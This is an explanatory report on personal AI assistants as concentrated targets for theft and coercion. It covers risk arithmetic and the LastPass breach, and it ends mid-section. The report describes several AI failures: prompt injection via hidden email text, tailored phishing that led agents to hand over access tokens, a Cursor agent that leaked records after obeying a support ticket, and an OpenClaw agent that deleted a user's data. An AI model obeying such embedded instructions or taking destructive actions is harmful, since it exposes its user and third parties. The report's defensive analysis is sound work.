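# Personal AI Assistants as Concentrated Targets for Theft, Takeover and Coercion

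## What a personal AI assistant can reach and what it knows

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that acts for one person across their accounts and services, usually with a lasting memory of them. Earlier chatbots answered questions and stopped when the user closed the window, but the assistants people use in late 2026 keep working between conversations, for hours or days. They open websites, write emails, rearrange appointments and fill shopping baskets. They need access to the user's accounts to do this, and they become more useful as they get more access.

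That access also makes an assistant worth attacking. Capture means that someone other than the user gains the assistant's data or its power to act, whether through theft, hijacking, threats or a legal order. What a captor gains depends a good deal on how the company or volunteer group built the assistant.

### Muse, dots and OpenClaw

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. People can talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. The free tier will be enough for most of them, according to Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Users choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it has. For email, they can let it only read messages or also send them. Muse can also browse the web, fill in forms, negotiate bills and pay through Link, Stripe's checkout service, which generates a single-use card number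 to hide the real one.

Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, a walled-off share of a server that behaves like a separate computer. The machine also holds the user's data and the credentials for every connected service. Meta has announced a version that it could not read itself, and a second program, Sentinel, already checks what Muse sends to the internet. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. It asks for approval before it sends an email or buys something, but lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead without a new request. Meta chose not to require approval for everything because, its executives told Axios, people who must approve every small step start approving by reflex.

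OpenAI responded three weeks later with dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents" and which live inside ChatGPT. At first only subscribers to the more expensive plans could have one. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to the Plus plan, which costs $20 a month (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). According to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026), a dot can connect to email and calendars from Google, Microsoft or Apple's iCloud, to files in Google Drive, and to plugins for health and finances. The full catalogue has more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement.

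Each dot has its own computer and browser in OpenAI's cloud, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Since 2 December, a dot can sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords once the user approves, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). It then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, so one approval covers every visit until then. The user must still take over to change a password or transfer money, and must approve each purchase. Within those limits, a dot starts work without instructions. In *Dots opens up* (2026), the journalist Sabrina Ortiz, a self-described sceptic about such agents, recounts setting one up with a few taps and then receiving observations she had not asked for.

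OpenAI also lets people link their financial accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, a company that passes bank data to other firms' apps. The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks* reports that the connection covers more than 12,000 institutions, including Bank of America and Charles Schwab. ChatGPT can view balances, spending, subscriptions and upcoming payments, but it cannot move money or see full account numbers. It also keeps "financial memories", notes on the user's goals and holdings, which the user can erase.

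OpenClaw, by contrast, is a free, open-source program that its owner installs on a computer they control, often a spare Mac or a rented server, and instructs through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can reach whatever the owner allows on that machine, which may include files, the browser and the command line, plus any online account for which the owner supplies a key. Its settings, keys and notes are ordinary files in a folder, and criminals have already targeted them. The language model behind OpenClaw usually runs at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, so the text it works on leaves the owner's machine. A timer prompts the program about every half hour to check for tasks.

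No company sets OpenClaw's limits on the owner's behalf. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, described on X how an OpenClaw agent deleted some of her data after she gave it access to her email, an incident Axios mentioned in its report on Muse. The deletion was an accident, and no outsider took over the agent or gained anything, but it gives an idea of how fast an agent with wide permissions can do damage.

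### Credentials, authority and memory

All three products gather the same kinds of things, which are worth distinguishing because different people value them differently.

A credential is anything that proves the right to enter an account, such as a password, a key, a token or the six-digit code a bank texts to a customer. A token is a string that a service issues so that software can act on an account without the password. Like a hotel key card, it gives limited access for a limited time, and the service can cancel it without requiring a new password.

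Assistants mostly use tokens to get into a user's accounts. When someone connects Gmail to ChatGPT, they log in on Google's own page, and Google lists the permissions ChatGPT requested. If the user agrees, Google gives ChatGPT a token. ChatGPT never receives the password. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), written for business customers, describes how the company stores a long-lived "refresh" token in encrypted form and exchanges it for short-lived ones whenever the assistant needs to fetch something. The cookie that keeps a dot signed in to a website does much the same job as a token.

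Authority is the power to act, such as by sending an email, moving an appointment or placing an order. It is separate from the credential, and someone can exploit it without holding one. OpenAI keeps tokens and passwords from the password manager 1Password out of the text that the model reads, so that nobody can trick the model into revealing them. That is a sensible precaution against prompt injection, in which an AI follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email or web page, as if the user had given them. But an email that looks like a courier's delivery notice could contain a line, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the latest message from the bank to a given address. An assistant that obeyed would leak the message even though its tokens stayed safe. OpenAI concedes, in a passage that Xcelcor quotes, that its defences reduce the risk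 of such unwanted actions but do not eliminate it.

The standard remedy for excess authority is least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. An assistant looking for a free Thursday, for example, should be able to read the calendar but not the photo library. Muse follows this rule by separating permission to read mail from permission to send it, and Meta told Axios that users can limit a permission to a single task, transaction or period of time.

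ChatGPT's connection to Google encourages users to grant broad access. If a user leaves some of the permissions unticked, ChatGPT may report that it needs all of them, and OpenAI's help page advises going back and choosing "Select all". Users have another chance to set limits when the assistant tries to act. The options OpenAI describes include refusing, approving a single action, approving all future low-risk actions, and "Always allow". The last ends the prompts for supported actions on an eligible personal account, which gives busy users an obvious reason to choose it.

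Assistant memory is the stored notes, logs and summaries an assistant keeps about its user between tasks. Meta gives the example of an assistant that has learned friends' dietary restrictions and applies them before it sends dinner invitations. Assistants record much of this material without the user dictating it. A study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries found that the AI had initiated most of them and that they often held psychological or personal details, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026). Memory also draws on connected accounts. When it is switched on, OpenAI may use eligible information from a linked Gmail, Calendar or Drive to personalise ChatGPT.

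An assistant's memories can be hard to delete. Muse's user can tell it to forget a particular thing, but Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that a dot's user "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing between ChatGPT and the dot but doesn't erase what the dot already has, so the user has to delete the whole dot. In ordinary ChatGPT, the summary built from a conversation can remain for 30 days after the conversation is deleted, according to OpenAI help pages cited in Rojas (2026), *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*.

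### Who would want them

Credentials are the familiar way for a thief to get money. Stolen tokens and passwords work from the thief's own computer, and the thief can sell them to other criminals. The assistant's authority to act is useful mainly while the hijack lasts, and requiring the user to approve purchases takes away a lot of its value. That rule helps less against a thief who has logged in as the user, because some of the approval requests will then go to the thief. Memory looks like the least profitable of the three, but a criminal can use it to work out whom to impersonate and which accounts are worth the effort. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, made this point to The Record about bank accounts linked to ChatGPT. She said view-only access is safer than an agent that can move money, but whoever takes over the ChatGPT account may still get a single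 picture of the victim's balances, debts, spending and goals.

For an abusive partner, the order is nearly reversed. Someone who shares a home with the victim may already know the phone's passcode, so a stored password adds little. He most wants the record of where she has been, whom she has written to and what she is planning. Meta and OpenAI both give users a log of what the assistant has done and what it is working on. The log is a good safeguard against a misbehaving assistant, but anyone who picks up the unlocked phone can read it too. The partner can also use the assistant's authority to cancel an appointment, decline an invitation in her name or delete a message before she sees it.

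An investigator with a court order has no interest in spending the user's money and little need for credentials, since the order can go straight to the bank or the email company. The assistant's memory is more useful, because some of it exists nowhere else. A bank holds transactions and a clinic holds test results, but only the assistant's provider (or, with OpenClaw, the owner's own disk) holds a dated sentence that connects the two and draws a conclusion. That conclusion may be wrong. If the software wrote most of the entries without being asked, a guess about someone's state of mind can end up in a file looking like something the person said.

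### One user's day

Colleen is an invented user, but everything her assistant does is close to something Meta or OpenAI advertises, or something a journalist has seen a dot do. She is 44 and keeps the books for a school district in Ohio. Her assistant runs on its provider's servers, as Muse and dots do. She has connected it to her email, bank, calendar, health records and photos. Her husband, Neil, knows the passcode to her phone.

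Colleen's assistant reads 31 new emails overnight. One is her internet bill, which is $18 higher than last month's, and the assistant drafts a complaint before she wakes. Any of the other 30 could have carried hidden instructions. At breakfast the assistant alerts her that her daughter's dentist appointment clashes with an audit meeting. She taps once and it moves the appointment to Friday at four, so the calendar now shows where her daughter will be then.

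At 10 a.m. she lets the assistant sign in to her clinic's website to get a blood test result. The result calls for a second test, so the assistant books one and notes that she would rather her employer did not find out. It stays signed in to the clinic's website. Over lunch it notices that the television she bought last month is now $300 cheaper, finds the receipt in her email and the payment in her bank records, and asks whether to request a refund of the difference.

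In the afternoon it fills in an insurance claim for hail damage, using the policy, the roofer's quote and two pictures of the roof, each stamped with the time and place. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports a similar job in a trial by the technology writer Casey Newton, whose dot completed an insurance broker's document from a lease, budget papers and city websites. This is convenient because the user doesn't have to search four places for the information.

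Around six, she gets an email that appears to come from her bank. It warns of a $2,400 payment and asks her to call a number at once. The assistant finds no such payment in her transactions, sees that the number is not the bank's, and warns her. It can make this check only because it can see both her inbox and her bank account.

At ten in the evening she asks the assistant what it would cost to rent a two-bedroom flat on her own, something she has not mentioned to Neil. It checks her balances, suggests a rent limit and starts watching the listings.

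An assistant's blast radius is everything an attacker can read, change or spend after one successful capture. By bedtime, Colleen's includes her mail, her finances, an open login session with the clinic, her daughter's Friday schedule and a note about a flat. Most of this existed before she had an assistant, and a thief with only her email password could have reached much of it, because most websites send password resets by email. The assistant has added the open sessions, standing permission to act, and notes that connect different parts of her life.

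Some people who understand the risk refuse to give an assistant this access. Cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love the help but does not trust Muse, dots or their rivals with his email, banking details or health records. If Colleen had done the same, no assistant would have held her clinic session or her flat search, but she would have faced the six o'clock email alone. She needs to know whether a captured assistant would harm her more than the threats it removes would.

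## When putting everything in one place raises or lowers risk

Colleen can roughly estimate her risk by multiplying, for each of her accounts, the chance that a thief gets into it this year, p, by what she would lose if one did, L. The sum of p × L over all the accounts is her expected loss for the year, meaning the average over many such years, in most of which she would lose nothing.

An assistant should lower each p to a smaller chance, p′, by catching things like the fake bank email. But it also adds a yearly chance, q, of capture, in which she would lose every account at once. Capture may do extra harm, H, that comes only from having her data together. For example, a blackmailer might find her test result next to a note saying she doesn't want her employer to know.

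### The break-even chance of capture

On average, the assistant leaves her better off as long as q stays below this figure:

break-even q = sum of (p − p′) × L ÷ (sum of L + H)

The part before the division sign is the loss the assistant prevents in a year, and the part after it is everything she could lose if the assistant is captured. Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot did a similar calculation for passwords in *Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User*. They counted the user's effort as well as the losses, because keeping a strong, unique password for every account becomes impossible as accounts multiply.

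Suppose Colleen has ten accounts worth $1,000 each, and each has a 2% chance of being broken into in a given year. (These round numbers are illustrative, not measured.) Her expected loss is 10 × 2% × $1,000, or $200 a year. If the assistant cuts the 2% to 0.5%, her expected loss falls to $50. The assistant saves her $150 a year on average but puts $10,000 at risk in a single event, so the break-even q, the yearly chance of capture, is 150 ÷ 10,000, or 1.5%. She gains on average if she expects a capture less often than about once in 67 years. If the combined data would add $5,000 of harm, the amount at risk is $15,000 and the break-even falls to 1.0%.

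The number of accounts doesn't change the break-even. With a hundred accounts of the same kind, the assistant would prevent $1,500 of losses and put $100,000 at risk, which is 1.5% again. When H is zero and the accounts are alike, the break-even is p − p′. On average, then, gathering accounts together does no damage in itself, and the net effect depends on how much protection each account gets in return.

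An account is therefore worth connecting only if the assistant lowers that account's risk by more than q. Suppose Colleen also has a $20,000 investment account that thieves get into in 0.2% of years, and the assistant would cut that to 0.1%. Connecting it saves her an average of $20 a year but adds $20,000 to the amount at stake, so the break-even value of q for the whole collection drops from 1.5% to under 0.6%. She should leave the account out unless she is confident that q is below 0.1%.

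### Email already opens most accounts

The calculation so far treats the ten accounts as independent, but most of them allow password resets by email, so a thief who controls the email account can get into those too. *Email as a Master Key*, by Li, Wang and Sun, described the registered email account as a single point of failure years before companies sold personal AI assistants.

Between August and October 2024, Wang, Arora and Reiter, in *The 2FA Illusion*, tested the login and password-reset steps of 50 major websites, including shops, banks, airlines and social networks. Of the 49 sites that let a user log in with a single proof of identity, 44 (89.8%) let anyone who could read the owner's email take over the account. Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a texted code, helped less than users might expect. Of the 33 sites that offered it, 18 still allowed a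 password reset by email alone. A thief would then also need the second proof, but 12 of the 33 accepted a code sent by email.

Those figures probably overstate how easily a thief gets in. They don't account for the extra checks that some sites run when a login comes from an unfamiliar device or place, because outsiders cannot see how those checks work. The sample was also small and covered only large sites.

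If Colleen also has an email account that can reset the other ten, and thieves take it over in 1% of years, her expected annual loss without an assistant rises by 1% × $10,000, from $200 to $300. If the assistant cuts email takeovers to 0.5%, her loss with it is $50 from email plus $50 from the other accounts, or $100. It now prevents $200 a year, and the break-even q rises from 1.5% to 2.0% (leaving aside the extra $5,000). The assistant is easier to justify because Colleen's risk was already concentrated, since an email thief could take the same $10,000 she would lose in a capture.

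These sums don't account for overlapping losses. If one thief guesses her shop password and another takes her email in the same year, the sum counts the shop's $1,000 twice. The error is only about $2 in the $300 when the events are independent, but it grows when one cause leads to several losses, such as malware that steals both her saved passwords and her assistant's login.

Email complicates the account-by-account test. An assistant that can read Colleen's inbox can also read the password reset codes sent there, so whoever captures the assistant may get into accounts she never connected to it. Not connecting her investment account protects it only if the provider requires more than an email to reset the password.

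### Rare losses, refunds and richer targets

Two arrangements with the same average loss can carry very different risks of losing everything. At the 1.5% break-even, in the version with ten accounts and no email, Colleen loses an average of $200 a year with or without the assistant. Without it, she loses nothing in about 82% of years and one account in about 17%, and separate thefts almost never empty all ten accounts in the same year. With it, she loses nothing in about 94% of years but loses everything in about one year in 67.

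Whether that is a fair swap depends on how much money she would have left. If the $10,000 is most of the $12,000 she owns, losing it all hurts her far more than ten times as much as losing a single account. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that the harm from a loss depends on the share of a person's wealth it takes. On that assumption, her break-even q is about 0.7%, half the figure based on averages.

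Refunds lower the break-even further. Suppose banks and shops refund 80% of whatever thieves take, but the $5,000 of harm from exposed data cannot be refunded. The assistant then prevents only $30 a year of losses that Colleen would bear herself. A capture would cost her $2,000 in unrefunded money plus the $5,000, so the break-even falls to about 0.4%. An assistant that mainly prevents refundable card fraud is a bad trade if a capture would expose information that cannot be made private again. Some of that harm cannot meaningfully be given a dollar figure, because no company can make her employer forget a diagnosis or make Neil forget that she was pricing a flat.

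The sum also treats q as fixed, but attackers choose where to spend their time. Criminals who hijack accounts by hand tend to check first whether a victim is worth more work, looking for financial records, logins to other services and personal details. An assistant has all of these in one place. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* argues that this will make assistants valuable targets, since a break-in would yield both the accumulated data and access to the connected services. If q is 0.5% for someone with ten accounts and 2% for someone with fifty, the same assistant can lower risk for one and raise it for the other, even if it protects every account equally well.

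Having little money offers little protection, because attackers sometimes break into the company instead of individual customers' accounts. The thieves who copied encrypted vaults from the password manager LastPass in 2022 could take every customer's vault and decide later which ones to try to decrypt.

### The measured benefit

Everything above depends on how far an assistant lowers p, and there is little evidence on that. The closest established product is the password manager, a program that keeps all of a user's passwords behind one master password and can generate a new one for each site. It should stop a common attack in which criminals try a password leaked from one site on others. The attack works because many people reuse passwords. *Studying the Impact of Managers on Password Strength and Reuse* (2017) cites earlier research in which 43% of participants did so, often with only a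 small change.

Yet two studies of people's real passwords in everyday use, both reviewed in the 2017 paper, found that password managers had no significant effect on reuse or strength. The paper points out that this evidence is limited because recording how someone entered a password does not show where it came from. A browser can fill in an old, reused password as easily as a manager fills in a random one. A manager probably helps with reuse only if people let it create their passwords. No study seems to have followed people with and without a manager and counted the accounts that thieves took over, which is the number needed for Colleen's sum.

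Phishing test results for AI systems that read email depend heavily on who wrote the test emails. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) had six AI agents manage an inbox. All six caught every phishing email taken from public collections and complied with none of the requests. Many of those emails came from mid-2000s collections.

The researchers then tailored attacks to each agent. One AI model wrote phishing emails from a set of instructions, and another revised the instructions based on how the target agent responded, keeping only revisions that fooled it more. The researchers barred crude tricks such as fake system commands, and a third model rejected instructions that produced implausible emails. The resulting emails read like ordinary office messages. In one, a "senior integration architect" thanks a colleague for an update, mentions Thursday's meeting and asks for an access token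 to finish a setup. The agent based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 did not detect the trick and complied.

Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.12 on the researchers' susceptibility scale, where higher is worse, for unrefined AI-written emails and 0.95 for the tailored ones. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash barely changed. In an evaluation of nine agents, four detected fewer than 10% of phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of the malicious requests.

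Two features of the test made the agents look worse than they might in real use. The researchers counted an agent as detecting a phishing email only if it reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from it, so an agent that wrote back to refuse counted as having missed it. This may partly explain why GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 missed many emails but complied less often. The agents also saw only the email, whereas Colleen's assistant caught the fake bank alert by checking her bank records. However, a criminal can buy the same assistant as the victim and practise on it, much as the researchers did, but has no equivalent way to practise on Colleen.

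People fall for phishing too, at rates between 9% and 20% in controlled simulations, according to figures collected in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026). The same paper found that email agents can fail more than 97% of the time when an adversary deliberately picks the worst standing instructions for them. That is a worst case and isn't a good estimate for a typical setup. The risk also depends on who makes the decision. If Colleen would fall for 15% of phishing emails and her assistant misses 10%, and the two err independently, only 1.5% get past both. If the assistant answers email by itself, 10% get through. If she reads less carefully because the assistant is there, her own rate will rise above 15%.

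*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested AI as an adviser during a scam. The researchers tuned a small Korean language model that scored 0.98 on detecting scams, then took volunteers through a simulated scam in five stages. Warnings that predicted the caller's next line raised the volunteers' suspicion the most. But for ethical reasons the volunteers knew beforehand that a call might be a scam, so they started out suspicious, and greater suspicion doesn't necessarily mean people lose less money.

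*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports trials in which users rated their trust and confidence before and after a session with a scam detector. The paper treats the changes as exploratory, not as a controlled effect. Evidence from outside such trials is patchier. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) describes earlier work on phone scams that ran into biased data, invented details in the output and low recall, meaning the models missed many real scams.

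Researchers have measured how well AI systems sort messages and how suspicious volunteers feel, but apparently not how much less people lose in a year when they use an assistant. The cut from 2% to 0.5% in Colleen's calculation is therefore a guess, and the table shows how far the break-even point moves if that guess is wrong.

| Yearly chance of losing each account, with the assistant (2% without) | Break-even q | Break-even q with $5,000 of harm from combined data |
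|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 2.0% (no protection) | 0% | 0% |

If tailored phishing fools the assistant more often than it would have fooled Colleen, then p′ is higher than p, and she is worse off on average even if nobody ever captures the assistant.

### Arguments over access across apps

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, has argued against giving assistants this much access. Phones and computers normally keep apps apart. Signal, for example, has no access to a user's calendar, she said in remarks reported by Computer Weekly. An assistant works by crossing those boundaries, and "that access is an attack vector", she told Nolan (2025) in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*. Signal's end-to-end encryption lets only the devices in a conversation read the messages, but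 it can't stop an assistant from reading them on the screen after the phone has decrypted them.

In November 2026, Signal announced that its apps would block screenshots on Apple's iOS 27 and stop AI assistants from capturing the screen on Android where Signal can detect them (Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the block, which is on by default, as a "useful new barrier" (Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*). Whittaker concedes that the block is incomplete, because an assistant might still read files stored on the device, Signal cannot yet offer the same protection on Apple's desktop computers, and users can turn it off. She wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give every developer a simple way to exclude an app from AI access.

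Judged account by account, her argument is strongest for Signal. Thieves rarely get into someone's Signal messages, so an assistant can hardly lower that risk, and connecting the messages mostly increases what a thief could gain by breaking into the assistant. Email is different because the provider already holds the messages, and a thief who gets into the account can reset other passwords.

Whittaker also writes that once an assistant has captured a conversation, everyone in it loses privacy, a harm that Colleen's sum leaves out. If Colleen's sister writes to her about a divorce, the sister bears part of the risk of capture without being asked and gets none of the protection.

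Meta replied in Nolan's article that some of its AI tools, such as scam detection, make people safer, and that its AI features run only when users choose them. It also said its assistant could not read messages unless someone sent them to it. That was in 2025, before Muse. Whittaker now objects that people setting up agents such as Muse are encouraged to grant deep permissions, often through accessibility settings meant to help people use their apps. Meta's reply addresses the user's consent but does not help the sister.

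Developers also defend these assistants as convenient. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, predicted that its assistant Copilot would be able to do a user's Christmas shopping by following family group chats to learn who wants what. In The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, Whittaker lists what Copilot would need to do this, including access to her credit card, browser and calendar, and permission to message her siblings on her behalf. She calls this "a kind of a backdoor", and elsewhere she dismisses the benefits as "yawn-inducing conveniences".

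The disagreement is partly about how much the time an assistant saves is worth, which only the user can judge. If Colleen values that time at $300 a year, she can add it to the $150 of losses the assistant prevents, and her break-even rises from 1.5% to 4.5%. Somebody who shops online twice a year might add $10. Neither can put a value on the harm to other people. Keeping apps separate also has security risks, as the fake bank alert showed.

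Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, focuses on what the combined data would reveal. Spotify may know that someone is playing a list called "depressing songs", but an assistant could compare that with their latest messages, and who sent them, and work out why they are sad. This is the H in Colleen's sum. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, count leaks through combined sources among the least-protected risks in a survey of research on AI agents and privacy. They also found no benchmark that tests an agent across all the kinds of data it touches under a single privacy policy, so figures like the $5,000 remain guesswork.

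Privacy International grants that assistants could improve security. Antivirus software already needs deep access to a computer, and an assistant with similar access could also watch for threats. The group worries that companies would share the resulting data without explaining how, or that attackers would use the feature for their own purposes. It wants assistants to have narrow permissions that expire, no "accept all" button, on-device processing where possible, and independent audits. Its example of Microsoft's Recall suggests that pressure can work. Recall, which regularly takes pictures of a user's screen so that they can search for things they have seen, drew heavy criticism in 2024. In one analysis, messages deleted from apps stayed in Recall's database. Microsoft relaunched it switched off by default, with encrypted storage and filters for passwords and card numbers.

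OpenAI defends its agents by pointing to user control. When it launched an earlier agent that could work with people's connected accounts, it said that users were "always in control" and that the agent would ask before any consequential action. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* points out that OpenAI admitted in the same announcement that the product "introduces new risks". The group objects that this approach leaves users to weigh the trade-off and decide what to hand over. Someone in Colleen's position would have to decide without knowing p′, q or H.

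People seem willing to make that decision anyway, even when their goal is privacy. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) interviewed 12 people about managing their privacy across apps, then showed 116 Americans storyboards of nine imagined AI agents that could help. The favourites all made changes for the user, such as clearing out old posts. Tools that only supplied information were less popular, and participants often trusted the AI to be more accurate than their own efforts. None of the agents existed, so the study measured which agents people wanted, not how well the agents would protect them.

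Two of the 116 participants worried that such an agent would be a single point of failure, where one mistake could spread through all their linked accounts. Xu and Li take the worry further, arguing that an agent needs access everywhere to protect someone's privacy everywhere, and that it has to read material that strangers wrote. They cite a case involving Cursor, a coding assistant connected to a company's database. It followed instructions in a support ticket, looked up confidential records and posted them where the ticket's author could see them. Xu and Li did not test how often an agent would fail like this, so they give no estimate of q. But they do identify a route to capture that a password manager lacks, since it stores credentials and does not take instructions from the messages its owner receives.

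## Password-manager breaches

People entrusted all their logins to one company long before anyone sold a personal AI assistant. The password manager LastPass launched in 2008, and in 2022 thieves copied its backups, which held roughly 30 million customers' vaults. No assistant provider is known to have lost so much at once, so the LastPass theft is the closest available guide to the effects of such a loss. LastPass had designed its product so that a theft like this should do little harm, and the years since have tested that design.

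### A vault the company cannot open

Someone who uses a cloud password manager remembers one master password, which the app on her own device turns into an encryption key. The app puts the master password and her email address through a hash function, which scrambles its input into a fixed-length string and is practically impossible to reverse. It then feeds the result back in many times. LastPass's default in 2022 was 100,100 rounds. The app uses the resulting 256-bit key to encrypt her passwords and notes before uploading them. The encrypted collection is called her vault.

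The email address serves as a "salt", so two people with the same master password get different keys, and a thief has to attack each vault separately. The many rounds also slow the thief down, because he has to run all of them for every master password he guesses. The owner runs them only once when she logs in, which causes a short wait.

To log her in, the app hashes the key once more and sends only the result, which the server compares with the copy it received when she signed up. The company never receives the master password or the key, so it cannot read the vault. Vendors call this "zero-knowledge encryption".

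### From a developer's laptop to the backups

LastPass kept its backups in storage rented from Amazon. A thief needed three keys to read them: one to access the storage, one to decrypt the files, and one to decrypt that second key, which LastPass stored in encrypted form among its source code. Only four senior engineers had the third key, and they kept it in their own LastPass vaults. The fullest account of how thieves collected all three is *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

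In August 2022 an intruder got into a LastPass software developer's company laptop. LastPass never learned how, because the intruder covered their tracks and a scheduled system upgrade took place around the same time. The intruder waited for the developer to pass the login checks, then used his access to copy 14 of about 200 source code repositories, which included an encrypted file key. An Amazon security alert revealed the break-in on 11 August. LastPass rebuilt the affected systems but believed the stolen key was useless without another key kept in the engineers' vaults.

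On 12 August an attacker got into the home computer of one of those four engineers. The ICO had no proof that the same people carried out both break-ins. The attacker used a known and serious flaw in an old version of Plex, a program for streaming films, to install a keylogger, malware that records what someone types, and captured the engineer's master password. LastPass let its staff link their personal and work vaults, so one password opened both. The account also required a second proof of identity, but the attacker got past that by copying a cookie that marked the computer as trusted.

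LastPass replaced its Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August as a precaution. The attacker was in the engineer's vault on 19, 20 and 22 August, and the vault contained a working access key and the key that unlocked the file key. The attacker copied the backups between 19 August and 22 September. Another Amazon alert on 15 October went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff from LastPass's sister company, GoTo. Nobody was sure who should handle it, and LastPass's security team did not hear of it until 2 November. Customers learned on 22 December, four months after the copying began, that thieves had their vaults.

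Thieves stole LastPass's own secrets because one employee's vault held them and malware on his computer captured the vault's password. Strong encryption did not prevent this, but it greatly affected what the thieves could do next.

LastPass itself held the key to the backup files, and the thieves could immediately read everything protected only by that key. In the UK they got the email addresses and IP addresses of 1,631,410 people, the phone numbers of about 248,000 and the postal addresses of about 118,000. They could also read the web address of every site saved in a vault, because LastPass had never encrypted those addresses with the user's key. Site usernames, passwords, secure notes and saved form entries had a second layer of encryption, and the thieves still needed each user's master password to read them. In *LastPass Breach*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2022) called the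 news bad but "not an epic disaster".

Wladimir Palant (2022), a security researcher who had reported weaknesses to LastPass years earlier, noted that the web addresses showed who had access to what, so a thief could pick out the vaults worth attacking. The addresses also help with phishing, since a criminal who knows where someone banks knows which bank to impersonate.

### Guessing a master password offline

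A website can block someone after a few wrong passwords. A thief with a copy of the vault faces no such limit. He picks a guess, runs it through the rounds with the victim's email address, and checks whether the resulting key opens the vault. Two-factor authentication doesn't help, because it guards the login page and the thief is no longer using it. The average time to succeed is:

time = half the number of possible passwords × hashing rounds ÷ hash rate

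The half is there because a thief trying every possibility will, on average, find the right one midway through. Palant put the speed of an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that then cost about $2,000, at 88,000 guesses a second with 100,100 rounds each, a hash rate of about 8.8 billion rounds a second.

If a user's master password appears on a list of a billion passwords leaked from other sites, one graphics card would find it in about an hour and a half on average (½ × 1 billion guesses × 100,100 iterations per guess ÷ 8.8 billion iterations per second ≈ 5,700 seconds).

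A random twelve-character password with ten lowercase letters, one capital and one digit just satisfies LastPass's rules. There are about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ such passwords, and the same calculation gives 860,000 years. LastPass told customers in December 2022 that guessing would take "millions of years" if they had used its default settings. Palant called that a lie. His figure was lower even for a random password, and people rarely choose random ones. "Abcdefghijk1" also met the rules. He thought determined attackers would need months at most to guess the more complicated passwords that people make up.

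The number of rounds matters as much as the password, and it depended on when the customer joined. Palant (2023) gives LastPass's defaults as one round before 2012, 500 until 2013, 5,000 until 2018 and 100,100 until the breach, after which the company raised the default to 600,000. LastPass applied the increases to new accounts but left many old accounts unchanged. The table applies the formula to both passwords and to a third made of random words.

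| Master password | 1 round (before 2012) | 5,000 rounds (2013–2018) | 100,100 rounds (2018–2022) | 600,000 rounds (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a list of a billion leaked passwords | under a second | 5 minutes | 1.6 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Three random words from a list of 7,776 | 27 seconds | 1.5 days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Twelve random characters | 9 years | 43,000 years | 860,000 years | 5 million years |

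These times are for one card. A thousand cards would be a thousand times faster, and at one round they would crack even the random password in about three days. The number of rounds in the last column was adopted too late to protect the stolen vaults, because a thief's copy keeps the number it had on the day of the theft.

According to Palant, quite a few users reported that their accounts were still set to one round when the breach happened. Krebs on Security (2023) also reported complaints that LastPass had never upgraded people's settings. The company's chief executive said that corrupted items in a small percentage of vaults had stopped the automatic upgrade. Palant doubted this, because his own test account had no such fault and LastPass hadn't upgraded it either. LastPass finally upgraded that account in September 2023. Palant (2023) also learned that some older accounts at Bitwarden,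 a rival, had low round counts.

LastPass later advised customers with weak settings that they "may want to reset" their master password. A new master password protects only against future thefts, because the stolen copy of the vault still opens with the old one. Anyone at risk therefore had to change every password in the vault. In its December 2022 notice, LastPass had suggested this to customers who had not followed its defaults, but it told everyone else that they did not need to do anything. A customer from 2011 had little reason to know that the defaults had changed.

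### The thefts and the fine

Most stored passwords are not worth running a graphics card for a month to obtain, but cryptocurrency keys are an exception. Anyone with a wallet's private key, or the "seed phrase" of words that recreates it, can move the money, and no bank can reverse the payment. Some LastPass customers kept these keys or phrases in their vaults.

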